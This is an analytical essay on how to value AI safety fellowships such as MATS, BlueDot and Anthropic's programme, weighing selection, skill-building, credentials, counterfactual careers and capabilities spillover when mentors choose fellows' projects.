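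MATS's interviews with AI safety employers suggest that they give the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who has, and less to job interviews, credentials and even publications. Anthropic has gained this kind of evidence on more than 200 people through its own fellowship since early 2025.

A project deserves credit only for what it reveals about a candidate beyond what the cheapest alternative would. Some organisations told MATS they would like four-week work trials, which could assess four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. They also wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of qualities such as research judgement, speed and independence. *The Value of Reference Letters* (Abel, Burger and Piraino, 2020) found that attaching a reference letter to job applications in South Africa raised callbacks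 by 60%, with most of the effect among women. A letter takes little time to write, though the writer must have worked with the applicant.

A short test may not be a good substitute for research. CodeSignal scores were of little use in predicting which MATS fellows their mentors would rate highly, and some organisations told MATS that even three-month projects are often too short to show who can work without close supervision. Work trials would therefore be good for finding people who can quickly become useful in a particular team, but less good for finding people who can set their own research direction.

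### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, makes the best-known case for investing in people. She argues that someone can nearly double their own lifetime impact by spending a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for life. Bergal says the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people like them. For the second point, she relies on career stories and Coefficient Giving's surveys of what had influenced people in the field.

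In this argument, the friend is someone who would never have entered the field otherwise. If 80% of fellows enter the field and 75% of all fellows would have entered anyway, it takes 20 fellows to add one researcher. The multiplier still works if the effort per person is small enough. Spending an afternoon talking with each of 20 people would be an excellent use of time, but supervising 20 research projects might not be.

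80,000 Hours applies a discount of this kind to BlueDot. It says that nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now work full time in AI safety, and that if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but when BlueDot studied its 2022 course, it credited the course with at most 20 of the 123 alumni working in the field, or 16%. Even if displacement halved the total, about 50 careers would be an impressive result for a team of seven.

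BlueDot's courses are cheap and don't need a senior researcher for every few students, so they can be worthwhile even if they have a small effect on each person. A mentored project uses scarce mentor time, so it needs a larger effect per person. The same multiplier argument can therefore be convincing for an online course but weak for a mentored research project.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies for increasing technical safety research. Redwood employs researchers, while MATS places newcomers with mentors across the field. Shlegeris found it "very unclear" which had worked better, but he thought MATS was at least competitive and that anyone who had advised against working on MATS in its early days had been wrong.

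His reason was that MATS had helped to produce "a huge amount of AI safety research that I'm happy exists". This supports MATS's projects partly for their output, which is a different argument from valuing modest projects for the people they train. It also does not show how much of the research the same mentors and fellows would have done elsewhere.

Critics of the multiplier argument doubt that new researchers will have much time to contribute. One person who replied to Bergal guessed that perhaps half the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and would already put less money into the early stages of recruitment. Bergal answered that many people, including some undergraduates, do useful work within a year of getting involved. A shorter horizon lowers the total most for projects that bring in the most new people. If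 an added researcher has two useful years instead of five, the project's total falls from 6.25 to 4.75 when 75% would have entered anyway, and from 31 to 13 when 20% would have.

This criticism is weaker against the claim that fellowships speed up careers. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but that a career grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster. For someone like him, the later years of work don't count as a benefit of the funding or the fellowship, because he would probably have done that work without them.

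### Feeding AI capabilities work

Training could also do harm if fellows learn skills such as training language models and take them to capabilities teams, which make AI more powerful. MATS responded to this concern in 2023 by saying that most of its scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, since the typical scholar was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. It also guessed that one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, on the grounds that much capabilities work was pointless and safety had more easy problems left.

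Someone at MATS has since suggested that the right number is closer to 100 and reported that eight alumni work on safety for every one who works on capabilities. The ratio in the 2024 survey was 56 to one. Definitions may differ, but non-response could also explain part of the gap.

The eight-to-one ratio compares placements, so it has the same weakness as the placement rate. Suppose that of ten fellows, eight go into safety and one into capabilities, and that 7.5 would have gone into safety anyway. The harm from the one capabilities researcher should then be weighed against the benefit of half a safety researcher, not eight. If the capabilities researcher would otherwise have stayed out of AI, then at MATS's 2023 exchange rate the harm equals 0.1 to 0.2 of a safety researcher, or 20% to 40% of the benefit from added researchers. Someone who thinks a capabilities researcher does as much harm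 as a safety researcher does good would conclude that the project had done net harm, unless acceleration made up for it.

If the capabilities researcher would have done the same work without MATS, the project did no harm of this kind. If another fellow chose safety over capabilities because of MATS, the safety field gained someone who would otherwise have worked on capabilities. So MATS's claim that its scholars were heading into AI anyway is a real defence.

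MATS also said in its defence that it recruited mainly through AI safety communities, paid less than an industry internship, and required applicants to know the subject already. These barriers should keep out people who only want to learn machine learning, but they also favour people who were already on their way into AI safety. The programme makes less difference to whether those people enter the field.

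A further objection is that safety research can speed up AI development. One critic worried that methods for making today's systems behave well would help companies build more powerful ones without solving the harder problem of controlling systems much smarter than people. Placement data can't be used to test this, because such work counts as safety in those data. The risk depends on what a project studies, so a mentor who shares the worry has reason to care about the topic even when the main purpose is training.

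### Choosing between projects

A training effect can justify running a fellowship without justifying a weak project within it. MATS provides the stipend, office, cohort and a line on the CV whichever project a fellow chooses, so only the part of the training effect that differs between projects should influence the choice.

With a five-year horizon, raising a fellow's chance of entering the field by one percentage point is worth 0.05 researcher-years, or about two and a half weeks of work. A 12-week project whose output is worth as much, week for week, as a typical alumnus's later work contributes 0.24 researcher-years. To justify giving up all of that output, a different project would have to raise the fellow's chance of entering by about five percentage points more, or about ten if others would have done half of the fellow's later work anyway. One project could plausibly do that for a newcomer,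 but hardly for someone who already has a job offer.

If selection explains most of the alumni's success, mentors should judge projects by their output. They should give strong fellows the most valuable questions they can handle, as they would with a new employee, and drop replications whose results nobody needs. Fellows can evidently do research that is valuable in itself. Anthropic says that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, including a study of subliminal learning, in which one model passes on traits to another through apparently unrelated data.

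If fellowships improve outcomes mainly by building skill, a project with a dull result can be the better choice, as long as it teaches the fellow something they wouldn't soon have learned anyway. Repeating a known experiment may suit someone who has never trained a model. A fellow who can already do that would probably learn more from choosing a question, deciding when to abandon it, and explaining the decision to a mentor. MATS's interviewees called this kind of judgement essential and hard to teach. Those who hire for AI companies also wanted people who could find their way around a large shared codebase, which a fellow working alone on a small experiment won't practise.

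If credentials or contacts explain most of a fellowship's benefit, the project's topic matters less than the mentor and where the work appears. A fellow would do better on a routine project with a mentor whose judgement employers trust than on an exciting one with a mentor they don't know. The project should be small enough to finish and publish, and the mentor should see enough of the fellow's work to write a detailed reference. Where screening matters most, the mentor should also leave some important decisions to the fellow, because completing a fully planned project shows only that the fellow can follow instructions.

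In MATS's surveys, fairly similar numbers of alumni credit skill, a stronger résumé and contacts, so a mentor has little basis for focusing on only one of these. The fellow's own situation is often a better guide. Żurek points out that people who are less committed to AI safety when they join a fellowship may be less likely to stay, but the programme can make more difference to those who do. A project chosen mainly for its training value makes most sense for less committed fellows, even though a programme that admitted more of them would probably report a lower placement rate.
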